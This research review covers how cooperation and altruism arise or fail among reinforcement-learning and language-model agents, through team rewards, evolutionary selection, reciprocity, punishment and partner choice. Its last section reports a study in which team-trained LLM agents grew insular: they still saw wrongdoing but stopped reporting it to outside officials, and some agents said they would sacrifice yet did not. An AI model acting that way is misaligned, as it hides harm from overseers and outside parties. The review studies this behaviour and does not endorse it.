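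The evolved reward networks differed between the two tasks. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that rewarding agents whenever others received reward was enough. In Harvest, the two units had large and opposite effects, perhaps because agents also had to discourage one another from picking too many apples. A version that used the payoffs other agents expected, rather than those they had recently received, was less stable and generally did worse.

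### Strategies that spread by imitation

People who choose AI assistants can also copy one another. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users. Each had an assistant from one of three language models, instructed to act either for the group ("Collective") or for the user ("Selfish"). The models had written the assistants' strategies in advance, first in words and then as code, with 512 strategies per game for each combination of model and instruction.

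In every generation, users played four games of 20 rounds in random groups. Each then looked at one random peer and copied that peer's model and instruction with a probability that rose with the difference in payoff. The user received a new strategy of the same type, not the peer's exact strategy. Occasional mutations changed the model or the instruction. After 2,000 generations, the results were as follows, with welfare measured from the worst possible group total (0%) to the best (100%):

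| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common-resource game, players who take too much reduce what grows back, as in Harvest.

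Mutation was equally likely to turn a Selfish user into a Collective one as the reverse, so without selection each type would average 50%. By that standard, selection worked against Collective users in five of the six cases, including two of the three with small groups. Stronger selection generally reduced their share further. The researchers varied how sensitive copying was to payoffs, which can be expressed as the chance of copying a peer with the largest possible advantage:

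| Chance of copying | Public goods, 4 / 64 | Collective risk, 4 / 64 | Common resource, 4 / 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 53% / 23% | 26% / 24% | 61% / 36% |
| 73% (main experiment) | 40% / 11% | 18% / 9% | 56% / 19% |
| 98% | 18% / 4% | 24% / 3% | 12% / 6% |

The common-resource game seems to have gone well, though the label "Collective" explains little of that success. In the main experiment with groups of four, 43% of users had Gemini with the Collective instruction and 41% had Gemini with the Selfish one. Gemini's Collective and Selfish strategies behaved more alike than those of the other models, and both managed the resource well in small groups. Under the strongest selection, 87% of users had Selfish Gemini strategies, and welfare rose to 94%. High welfare in this game is therefore weak evidence that altruism survived.

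### Group selection or reciprocity

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of the users are Collective, about 6% of random groups of four consist entirely of Collective users, but almost no group of 64 does. If these all-Collective groups earn much more than others, users may copy their members, even though Collective users in mixed groups earn less than the other members.

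In a single round of the public goods game, that would not be enough. With a multiplier of 2, a contributor in a group of four loses 0.5 of each unit it contributes, no matter how many others do. When groups form at random, selection therefore works against contributors, as it did in the groups of ten.

Over 20 rounds, though, strategies can respond to what others did, because each player learns how many of the others contributed in the previous round. Gemini's typical Collective strategy was close to a rule of contributing only if all three others had just done so. Four players with exactly that rule earn 2 each per round, or 40 in total. If one of them is replaced by a player who never contributes, that player earns 2.5 in the first round. The others then stop contributing, and it earns 1 in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of 21.5. Contributing alongside players with this rule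 is therefore in a player's own interest, so it is mutual benefit rather than altruism.

The Collective strategies from Claude and GPT were closer to a more forgiving rule, which requires only one other contributor. A permanent defector grouped with three players who follow that rule earns 2.5 per round, or 50 in total, while the contributors earn 30 each. Contributing is altruistic in this case because a contributor would gain 10 by stopping. In the public goods game with groups of four, Collective Gemini users made up 17% of the population, compared with 13% for Claude and 9% for GPT. That order fits an explanation based on reciprocity, although the differences are small and the strategies within each set varied widely.

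A second experiment further weakens the group-selection explanation. The researchers had expected that if each user played only a few games, luck in the draw of groups would create the differences that selection between groups acts on, and that more games should average out this luck. But when they raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, the Collective shares in small groups barely changed, at 40%, 19% and 54%. Lucky groups therefore cannot be the main reason. Group selection in the Price equation's sense remains possible, because it depends on average differences between groups, not on luck.

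Group size also changed how much a contributor loses. With the multiplier fixed at 2, a contributor loses 0.5 of each unit in a group of four but 0.97 in a group of 64. Larger groups also make reciprocity harder. If players contribute only when all 63 others do, a single defector ends cooperation, but if they tolerate some defectors, those defectors can exploit them. Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would keep the contributor's loss at 0.5, and limiting the game to one round would remove reciprocity. Until someone runs those tests, the results show that large groups favoured selfish strategies, but not that group selection protected altruism in small ones.

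### Competing within one group or across many

The number of groups can matter as much as their size. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in another collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, then with probability *p* everyone loses what they have left. The researchers measured what each model earned alongside every other model, then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs.

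When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups met the target less often. In a population of 30 whose members mixed at random in groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share of 20.

For example, if all six players contribute 20, they reach the target and keep 20 each. If one contributes only 18, the pool is 2 short, and with *p* = 0.9 that player keeps 2.2 on average while the other five keep 2.0. The player who caused the failure does better than the rest of its group, although it keeps almost 18 units less than if it had contributed 20. In a larger population, it also competes with players from groups that reached the target and kept 20. This difference between a single group and a larger population agrees with Traulsen and Nowak's finding that having many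 groups favours cooperation more than having few, although changing the population size also alters how chance affects which model takes over.

The fair-share model's success is not clear evidence of altruism. When five others contribute exactly 20 and the risk is high, a player gets the highest payoff by contributing 20 too. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. Missing the target then had no consequences, so their contributions lowered their own payoff without helping anyone. Huynh and colleagues conclude that most of the models followed a fairly fixed habit, which selection can favour or eliminate depending on the other players in the population.

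They also cite a study, closer to Waibel and colleagues' comparison, in which researchers evolved the prompts given to language models. The prompts ended in defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that competition between groups, combined with repeated play, raised cooperation, mostly among members of the same group. That result concerns how agents respond to a rival group and does not establish that cooperative agents would leave more copies.

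### When cooperation pays the cooperator back

Several populations of language-model agents have stayed cooperative under purely individual selection. In most of them, an agent that cooperates can expect something in return.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. In a simulated population of 12 agents, the more successful ones left more copies until all had the same attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the population most often became cooperative for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. For the other two, it most often became neutral, and neutral strategies cooperated nearly as much as cooperative ones.

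The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a direct prompt show how much this depended on the starting mixture and on mistakes. "Noise" means that each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite:

| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers | Expected without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 2% | 33% |
| Equal numbers, with noise | 24% | 33% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 12% | 67% |
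| Two-thirds aggressive, with noise | 60% | 67% |

Without noise, cooperative strategies could spread even when they started as a minority. They earned about 3.0 per round with one another, while aggressive strategies earned about 1.9 against them, so cooperating was the better choice. Noise weakens this advantage because a strategy that retaliates may punish a partner who meant to cooperate but made a mistake. Across all models and prompts, an aggressive majority took over in 52% to 77% of runs with noise, close to the 67% expected by chance.

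The quality of the selfish strategies mattered too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies first, aggressive takeovers from an even start rose from 2% to 23%. A population that resists badly designed defectors may therefore still be vulnerable to better ones.

Retaliation works best in pairs, where it affects only the partner who defected. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone. This difference may help explain why selection favoured cooperation in one study and selfishness in the other, even though both used strategies written by language models.

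Agents can also reward others for cooperating with a third party. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12 agents took turns donating, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice, but donors learned how recipients had treated others. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups reached higher average scores than Gemini 1.5 Flash groups, which scored higher than GPT-4o groups. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways of withholding donations from free-riders. A donor with a good reputation could recover its donation later, so selection on individual wealth did not necessarily work against giving.

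Punishment has a similar effect. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes a preliminary study of a game in which diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Agents that imitated one another moved to cooperative strategies when punishment costs were higher, but this finding needs more systematic testing.

The most elaborate simulation, from *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), placed language-model agents in a hunter-gatherer society. They could hunt together, share food, rob, fight and reproduce. Each agent had one of four moral types, which its children inherited. Across 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did badly. Agents who helped everyone, or everyone who reciprocated, had the most stable survival.

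Part of that result follows from how the researchers defined selfishness. Their selfish agents invested in having children but gave them no further care, and newborns started with so little health that they typically needed food from a parent. A selfish line could therefore die out for lack of parenting even if its members gained a lot by cheating other adults. Hunting together also benefited the hunters, so the simulation is stronger evidence for cooperation in general than for altruism.

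### Changes that selection did not cause

Cooperation can rise over generations even if selection doesn't favour it, because a language model that writes the next generation's prompts can push them in one direction through its own tendencies. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, and they designed their own experiment to separate the effect of the model's tendencies from that of selection.

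The 20 agents solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their prompts. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts a model had rewritten from those of the five most profitable survivors. In a comparison condition, they removed and copied agents at random. Even there, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds, although with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. With market fines for wrong answers, accuracy reached 94%, significantly higher than in the comparison condition. Without such a comparison, researchers studying cooperation could mistake the model's tendency to write cooperative prompts for evidence that cooperation is advantageous.

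Selection can also change behaviour that nobody pays for or punishes. In another version of the market, agents paid for every token they produced, with no penalty for wrong answers. Token use fell by about half, and accuracy dropped from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have chosen this trade-off. If helping others requires extra messages or calculations, selecting for low running costs could reduce helping in the same way, even if the designer never compares helpful agents with selfish ones.

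## What happens when selfish agents join a cooperative group

A cooperative team may later have to work with agents that another designer trained to be selfish. The outcome depends on how much those agents can gain by exploiting the team and on how the team's members respond.

### Greed and fear

Researchers often measure the gain from exploitation with a *Schelling diagram*, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. It has one line for an agent's payoff if it cooperates and another for its payoff if it defects, both plotted against the number of its partners that cooperate. The gap between the lines is what the agent would gain or lose by changing its behaviour.

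The diagram has two danger signs. *Greed* means that an agent whose partners mostly cooperate earns more by defecting. *Fear* means that an agent whose partners mostly defect earns less by cooperating than by defecting too. For two players, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives the traditional names of the games with one or both signs. In this table, the first number in each pair is the payoff for cooperating and the second is the payoff for defecting:

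| Game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Danger signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) | 2 or 3 | −1 or 0 | Greed and fear |
| Stag hunt (the same game, with a bonus of 1.5 each if both help) | 3.5 or 3 | −1 or 0 | Fear |
| Chicken (cleaning costs 1, and each agent gets apples worth 5 if anyone cleans) | 4 or 5 | 4 or 0 | Greed |

Greed lets a single defector profit from a cooperative group, while fear makes it hard for a selfish group to become cooperative. In a task with fear alone, a few selfish newcomers earn less than they would by cooperating, but a large number can make defecting the better choice. In the stag hunt, this happens once more than a third of the population defects, if agents meet in random pairs.

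According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), the diagrams also help researchers find a game's equilibria. Where the two lines cross, for example, the group has a mix of cooperators and defectors in which nobody gains by switching strategy.

### What trained agents earn in mixed groups

Guo and colleagues drew a diagram for each of their nine tasks. They used agents trained on team reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors, combined them in different proportions, and averaged their payoffs over 30 episodes.

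In three tasks, the incentive to defect was mainly greed, meaning that a defector could gain from others' cooperation. In Cleanup, a defector eats while the others clean. In Coop Mining, two to four agents that mine gold together each get a reward of 8, while an agent that mines iron alone gets 1. Cooperators tend to neglect the iron, which leaves more for a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mixture they hold determines their payoffs when they meet. Defectors benefit from meeting cooperators.

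In the other tasks, including Coins and all three versions of Harvest, the incentive to defect was fear. A lone defector in these tasks earned less than it would have by cooperating. Even so, one defector severely reduced the other agents' returns in the open version of Harvest. Defectors there typically take the last apple in a patch. The cooperators, which have learned to leave plenty of apples on each patch, respond by picking even less. In a version that divides the apples between two rooms, it took more than one defector to do serious damage, because a defector that has emptied one room must find the entrance to the other.

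An agent that earns less by defecting than it would by cooperating may still earn more than the rest of its group, as in the earlier example of two players who each gave away 30% of their payoffs. The absence of greed therefore protects a group against learners that pursue their own reward, but not necessarily against a procedure that copies the group's highest earners.

The diagrams also depend on which agents the researchers used. Guo and colleagues classified the tasks by their rules as well, and the two methods often disagree:

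| Task | Game suggested by the rules | Danger signs in that game | Main sign in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Prisoner's dilemma | Greed and fear | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | Prisoner's dilemma | Greed and fear | Greed |
| Mushrooms | Chicken | Greed | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag hunt | Fear | Greed |
| Gift Refinement | Stag hunt | Fear | Fear |

The result for Coins is especially surprising. An agent gets 1 for each coin it takes, of any colour, and loses 2 whenever its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. If the partner never does so, the agent's payoff is the number of coins it collects. A selfish agent paired with a cooperator can therefore earn less than a second cooperator only by collecting fewer coins. If that happened here, the selfish agents were poor collectors, and a more skilled defector could have profited.

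*OpenSocialJax* (2026) presents diagrams for new versions of Harvest and Cleanup in which a language model, GPT-6-Luna, played all five agents. Prompts assigned each agent the role of cooperator or defector. In this Harvest, an agent earned more by defecting however many of its partners cooperated, so both greed and fear were reasons to defect. In Cleanup, only greed was a reason, because even a lone cleaner earned more than agents in a group where nobody cleaned. The finding that a lone defector in Harvest loses by defecting therefore does not hold for every version of the task and every kind of agent.

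### Agents that learn to exploit

Guo and colleagues' defectors had learned to play among other selfish agents. Testing whether cooperators are safe from selfish agents also requires training an agent against the cooperators. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) did this in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, using Coins with the same rewards as Guo and colleagues.

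They first trained 100 pairs of agents on individual reward and 100 on the sum of both players' rewards. The selfish agents took every coin they could reach, and the cooperative ones took only their own colour. The researchers then matched the two kinds in a tournament. Their published scores imply these average payoffs per game:

| | Partner is cooperative | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative agent** | 68 | −56 |
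| **Selfish agent** | 109 | 2 |

In Coins, an agent scores 41 points more by being selfish than by cooperating when its partner cooperates (greed), and 58 points more when its partner is selfish (fear), so the game is a full prisoner's dilemma for these agents. When a selfish agent replaces one of two cooperators, the pair's total score falls from 136 to 53.

The selfish agents in the tournament had not trained against cooperators either. In a further experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy and trained a new selfish agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated.

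Team reward had taught the cooperators to leave their partner's coins alone, but gave them no reason to learn how to respond when a partner took theirs. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, makes the more general point that if agents meet only cooperation in training, any defection is unfamiliar, so the designer can't guarantee how they will respond.

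### Switching a trained team to individual reward

A cooperative agent might also turn selfish if its own reward changes. A researcher could test this by training agents on a team reward until they cooperate, then switching them to individual rewards. No published experiment appears to have done this. Willis and colleagues ran their reward-sharing experiments in the opposite order, from selfish training to shared rewards.

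Urgun and Gungor's cooking experiment comes closest to a full change to individual reward. When the bonus for each intermediate step went only to the chef who performed it, the supplier stopped passing ingredients. But both chefs still shared the reward for finished soups.

Theory predicts that the cooperation would disappear, though perhaps slowly. Russell and colleagues derived an equation for agents that train on individual reward and either always keep or always change their partners. With two rounds per episode, learning rate *α* and a probability *p* of helping, the average rate of change is

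d*p*/d*t* = −4*αc* *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The rate is always negative but tiny when *p* is close to 1, because the agents rarely try defecting. By this equation, the fall from 99% to 90% takes about three and a half times as long as the fall from 90% to 10%. A researcher who switched the reward and watched briefly could therefore mistake slow unlearning for stable altruism. A large neural network may unlearn at a different speed, but the same mistake is possible whenever trained agents seldom explore.

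### Cooperating only with cooperators

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy adapts *tit-for-tat*, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In Coins, cooperation is a long series of movements, so the agent has no single move to copy. Their agent instead keeps both policies learned in training, the cooperative one and the selfish one.

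At each step, the agent compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates how the game would continue after each and estimates how much the partner gained. Once these gains add up to more than a threshold, the agent follows the selfish policy long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

This agent earned 63 points against a copy of itself, almost as much as two unconditional cooperators. Against the selfish agent, it earned −14 instead of −56. Its partner earned 33 more points by cooperating than by defecting, and a new selfish agent trained against it learned to cooperate.

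Measuring the partner's gain was essential. An agent that instead switched permanently to the selfish policy after any departure from the expected actions treated harmless differences as betrayal, and it earned only 2 points against a copy of itself.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to see the partner's rewards or train the partner's policy in advance. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible action, then estimates the partner's payoff by evaluating the result as if the two had exchanged places. It adds this estimate to its own expected reward to learn a cooperative policy, and subtracts it to learn a hostile one. The weight on the estimate works much like a sharing weight, but it applies to a guess about the partner's payoff. The method assumes that both players have the same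 actions and similar incentives.

A single agent of this kind could switch between the two policies to get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. This worked both when the researchers had fixed its policies and when it was still learning. The experiments included a small version of Cleanup, which Morri and colleagues limited to two players so that the agent could identify who defected and retaliate against that partner.

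They also describe work since 2018, including methods that reward agents for matching a partner's behaviour and agents that take into account how their actions will change what the partner learns.

### Reciprocity from uncertain loyalties

Baker's agents learned to reciprocate without being given a rule for when to retaliate. At the start of each training episode, Baker divided the agents into random groups, whose members shared rewards in random proportions. The agents saw only a noisy estimate of who shared rewards with whom, and some had better estimates than others. An agent could therefore use a partner's behaviour to judge whether that partner was worth helping.

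Baker then tested pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, without reward sharing or uncertainty. Agents trained on individual reward had learned to defect. Agents trained under uncertain sharing mostly cooperated with one another and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

When groups shared rewards equally in training and every agent knew who was in which group, reciprocity never emerged. These conditions amount to team reward within each group. An agent that knows its partner is a teammate gains by helping, whatever the partner does, so it has no reason to watch the partner's behaviour. Even a weak tendency would have counted as reciprocity, because Baker's threshold in this comparison was just one more defection against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

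In groups of three, agents trained with uncertainty also learned from watching a stranger play others. They usually defected against the stranger if it had been defecting and cooperated if it had been cooperating. Baker also reports cooperative outcomes in Cleanup and Harvest.

However, the same training produced coalitions against outsiders. In a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had teamed up to keep it from the food. Learning was also slow in this game, taking about 3.8 million episodes per 1,000 training updates. Baker did not continue training the agents on individual reward, so the tests show how they behave under selfish payoffs but not whether that behaviour would last under selfish training.

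### Choosing partners

Agents that can choose their partners can avoid defectors as well as retaliate against them. Wang and colleagues used the training system to group cooperative agents together, but agents can also learn to group themselves. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained a population of Q-learners on individual reward in the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, adding 1 to every payoff. In each round, every agent saw each other agent's most recent action and chose a partner, which could not refuse.

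When agents were matched at random, they learned to defect. When they could choose partners, they also defected at first, and after about 2,500 episodes they had become good at finding cooperators to exploit. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents retaliated against defectors, so exploitation brought less reward. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played a form of tit-for-tat.

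Agents that explored more passed through these phases faster but cooperated less in the end, because random defections harmed cooperators. Agents that explored too little never reached the cooperative phase. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem among agents that share one policy. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased or the payoffs became harsher, and it collapsed when heavy exploration was combined with harsh payoffs.

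Partner choice protects a group less well if agents can leave a partner but know nothing about the next one. Russell and colleagues' main rule is an example: two players stay together only if both cooperated. If everyone else in the group always cooperates, a newcomer that defects loses its partner but immediately draws another cooperator, so the loss doesn't deter it. Losing a partner deters defection only after enough defectors have joined to make a random new partner worse than a proven cooperator.

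They also analysed the opposite rule, under which players stay together only if both defected. In a two-round episode, this rule favours cooperation exactly as strongly as the first. An agent that cooperates under the first rule may get to keep a cooperative partner, while an agent that defects under the opposite rule risks being stuck with another defector, which lowers its later reward.

In their simulations of 1,000 agents, the population split under both rules into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected. Helping required little sacrifice, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1. Even so, the initial variance in cooperation rates was 0.05, below the 0.067 that the equation for average behaviour requires. Random differences in learning presumably created the rest. The researchers found that a higher learning rate increased these differences and could produce a cooperative group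 even if all agents started with the same policy.

Reputation can also matter when agents cannot choose their partners. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared groups of five playing Cleanup when members could identify one another and when they were largely anonymous. Both human players and AI agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable.

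The researchers gave the agents a concern for reputation by adding a term to their training reward. An agent lost about 2.7 for each unit its cleaning fell below the group's average, and about 0.18 for each unit above it. All the agents had this concern, so the experiment does not show what a newcomer without it would do. The formula seems to have a weakness, because each member that does not clean lowers the average the others are compared with, and the penalty disappears if nobody cleans.

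### Punishment and its free riders

Punishment can target defectors alone, unlike a refusal to contribute, but an agent has to give up some of its own reward to punish. In McKee and colleagues' Cleanup, for example, an agent could give up 4 points to take 40 from another.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analysed this problem in a public goods game with ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a pot that all participants share equally, so contributing leaves an agent 0.7 worse off when all ten take part. Agents can also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. Without punishment, defectors displaced contributors, and then agents left the game because the pot was nearly empty. Cooperation repeatedly recovered and collapsed.

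The researchers then added punishers, which contribute and also give up 0.35 in reward to fine each defector 2. A single punisher makes defecting unprofitable, since a defector saves 0.7 and loses 2. However, a contributor that doesn't punish earns 0.35 more than a punisher for every defector in the group. Punishers therefore learned to contribute without punishing, after which defecting again earned more than contributing. No starting mixture led to lasting cooperation. Dong and colleagues call this problem a *second-order social dilemma*, because the agents free-ride on the punishment that was meant to stop free-riding.

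Cooperation became stable from some starting mixtures if punishers also fined contributors that did not punish. It became stable from a wider range of mixtures when the researchers pushed contributors and punishers to act alike, by converting members of the rarer type to the more common one.

Dong and colleagues applied this second idea to Cleanup and Harvest by letting agents give up some of their own reward to reward or penalize one another. They also added a training term that encouraged agents that behaved similarly in the task to reward and penalize others similarly. In Cleanup with five agents, cooperation fluctuated at first, then settled into three agents eating apples and rewarding the two that cleaned. Without the term, the rewards that cleaners received rose and fell sharply during training, and the team did worse.

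The researchers gave this term to every agent. A selfish newcomer would arrive without it and could eat apples while others rewarded the cleaners. The experiments therefore show how designers can stabilize punishment and reward in a group they control, but not how such a group would withstand an agent from outside.

### Altruism or self-interest over time

Conditional cooperation changes the reason for helping. Suppose an agent's partner plays tit-for-tat, and after each round there is a probability *δ* of another. By refusing to help once, the agent saves *c* now but misses out on *b* in the next round, if there is one. Continuing to help is in its own interest if

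*δb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule with *δ*, the chance of another round, in place of *r*. In Baker's game, *δ* was 0.9 in training, so *δb* was 3.6, more than *c*, which was 2. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, an agent earns 20 by always helping and 4 by never helping. Because the agent gains by helping, its help is mutual benefit and not altruism. The agent should also stop helping if it learns that the current round is the last, whereas an agent trained on team reward would still have a reason to help.

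Selfish agents that cooperate to attract or keep good partners are also acting in their own interest. When agents in Cleanup transfer reward to cleaners, the cleaners are less altruistic and the agents rewarding them are more so, because a cleaner may now receive more than it would by eating apples.

A conditional cooperator can still be an altruist, however. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent takes its cooperative behaviour from a policy trained on team reward. It cooperates with a partner that always cooperates, even though that partner would never retaliate and a selfish agent would earn about 41 points more against it than an unconditional cooperator would. The agent stops cooperating only when its partner exploits it, so retaliation here protects altruism instead of replacing it.

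That protection can weaken if agents that never retaliate do better than those that do. Two unconditional cooperators in Coins earn 68 each, compared with 63 for two conditional ones, probably because the conditional agents sometimes retaliate by mistake. In Anastassacos and colleagues' population, unconditional cooperators also earned the most during part of training. An agent that punished a defector had a defection on its own record, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. The unconditional cooperators benefited from this punishment without damaging their own records. Most agents still played tit-for-tat until the end of training, so the advantage did not remove the group's defence. It did remove the defence in Dong and colleagues' model, where punishers had to pay for each fine.

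## Whether cooperation learned in a team carries over to other situations

A team reward might teach agents a habit of helping that lasts when the task or the partners change. Zarov and colleagues tested this on Avalon-M1-Mini, the 120-billion-parameter language model used in the organisations they trained on one shared reward. They put saved versions of the model into social dilemmas it had not been trained on.

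### One reward for an organisation of copies

One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It reads the task, plans the work and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, such as a data engineer or a tester. The copies differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done since the task began. They post on a message board, send one another direct messages and edit the same files. Each can also read the full record of any teammate's work.

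The 147 training environments included software projects, simulated trading and scientific research. Zarov and colleagues stopped each attempt at a time limit, which they raised from two hours to just over five during training. An organisation could earn more before the limit if its members divided the work well.

The environments attached rewards to particular actions, so the rewards triggered by an agent's own actions were something like its base payoff. Zarov and colleagues trained every agent on the organisation's total reward, which corresponds to a sharing weight *w* of 1.

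Among runs with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% at the start of training to close to 60% near the end. In a sports-betting task, for example, one specialist found no prediction model in the shared files, so it messaged the teammate building the model to ask about progress and offer help. The share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

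These changes would be expected from team reward, but they don't measure altruism. Zarov and colleagues counted plans and offers, and did not record whether the helpers triggered fewer rewards themselves. The longer time limit also gave specialists more chances to make at least one offer per run, but it can't explain all of the change in reviewing, because agents wrote and read roughly three times as much text for reviews per hour of work.

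### Giving, hunting and sacrifice in untrained games

The researchers saved ten versions of the model, called checkpoints, between step 50 and the end of training at step 200, and ran each game 30 times with each one. They did not report results before step 50, so the effect of the first quarter of training on play is unknown. Eight copies of the same checkpoint usually played together.

| | Step 50 | In between | End of training |
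|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of tokens given to a public good** | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 50–53% |
| **The same, when players can punish** | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| **Players who choose the stag** | 98% | Steady fall after step 100 | 56% |
| **Tokens spent against a rival team** | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
| **Survivors from a crew of eight (six at best)** | 5.2 | 5.6 at steps 186–190 | 5.1 |

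In the public goods game without punishment, agents gave generously in the first round at every checkpoint. From step 150 on, giving usually collapsed in later rounds. In 71% of those runs, nobody contributed in the last round, compared with 23% at step 100.

This collapse in contributions is evidence that the agents had not learned to value the group's total, because an agent that valued it would contribute even in the last round. Punishment kept contributions high throughout, but agents may have contributed only to avoid fines.

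In the stag hunt, the hunt succeeded only if at least six of the eight players chose the stag, while anyone who chose the hare was certain to get 4 tokens. Successful hunts fell from 2.97 out of three rounds to 1.47. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they chose the hare more out of fear than greed. The share of agents who cited the hare's safety rose from 84% to at least 96%, while openly self-interested language did not increase.

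Such caution can become rational once enough players share it. A player who chooses the stag needs at least five of the other seven to do the same. If each does so independently 98% of the time, success is almost certain. At 56%, the chance falls to about 34%, and if a failed hunt earns nothing, the stag must be worth about 12 tokens to match the certain 4. The players' choices were not independent, however. At 56%, independent players would have succeeded in about 24% of rounds, but these groups succeeded in 49%, so some groups must have kept cooperating while others stopped. Because a successful hunt benefits everyone who joins it, the decline reflects a loss of trust rather than a loss of altruism.

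The sacrifice game comes closest to altruism as this report defines it. A crew of eight in an underwater station has too little air for everyone, so two must leave, and almost certainly die, for the rest to survive until rescue. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. Deaths beyond the two required fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200.

At the step-200 checkpoint, two of the 30 crews ran out of air. Both had drawn lots, but the result was not binding, and most of the agents picked declined to go. One had written, "Happy to go if the group thinks I should", but was still aboard on the seventh day. These failures are weak evidence of a trend, because two failures distributed at random among all 300 runs would fall at the same checkpoint about one time in ten.

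Agents also shared a fishery, where they requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed. But the agents were told the quota, so they may simply have followed it as an instruction.

### Refusing harm, but reporting it less

Zarov and colleagues also tested three situations in which agents could take part in something harmful or report it to people outside the group. Almost no agent took part at any checkpoint during training, even when other agents pressured them to.

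Reporting declined in two of the three scenarios. In one, every run at step 50 included a report to an outside official, but from step 100 on at most 7% did. In another, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero. In the third, the share of agents who reported fell from 68% to below 40%, returned to 68%, and ended at 53%, not significantly different from its starting level. In their reasoning, the agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong, but by the last checkpoint, agents in 30% of the runs of one scenario no longer considered reporting.

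The researchers call this pattern "organisational insularity". They suggest that agents neglected outside reporting because training never rewarded it, but add that their experiments do not isolate the cause.

### What could have caused the changes

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional: agents kept cooperating when somebody enforced it or when it benefited them within the episode, but cooperated less when it depended on trust. That description fits the games fairly well. It is harder to say whether the team reward caused the change, because the researchers lacked the computing power to train a comparison model on the same tasks with one agent working alone.

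Longer reasoning is another possible explanation. In the stag hunt, the average agent's reasoning grew from roughly 700 words to 1,100. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that models with more reasoning ability cooperate less in economic games and punish norm-breakers less. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. If reinforcement learning on hard tasks makes any model more calculating, a single agent might have changed in the same way. But longer reasoning doesn't easily explain the rise in giving to 81% by step 100, or the later recovery.

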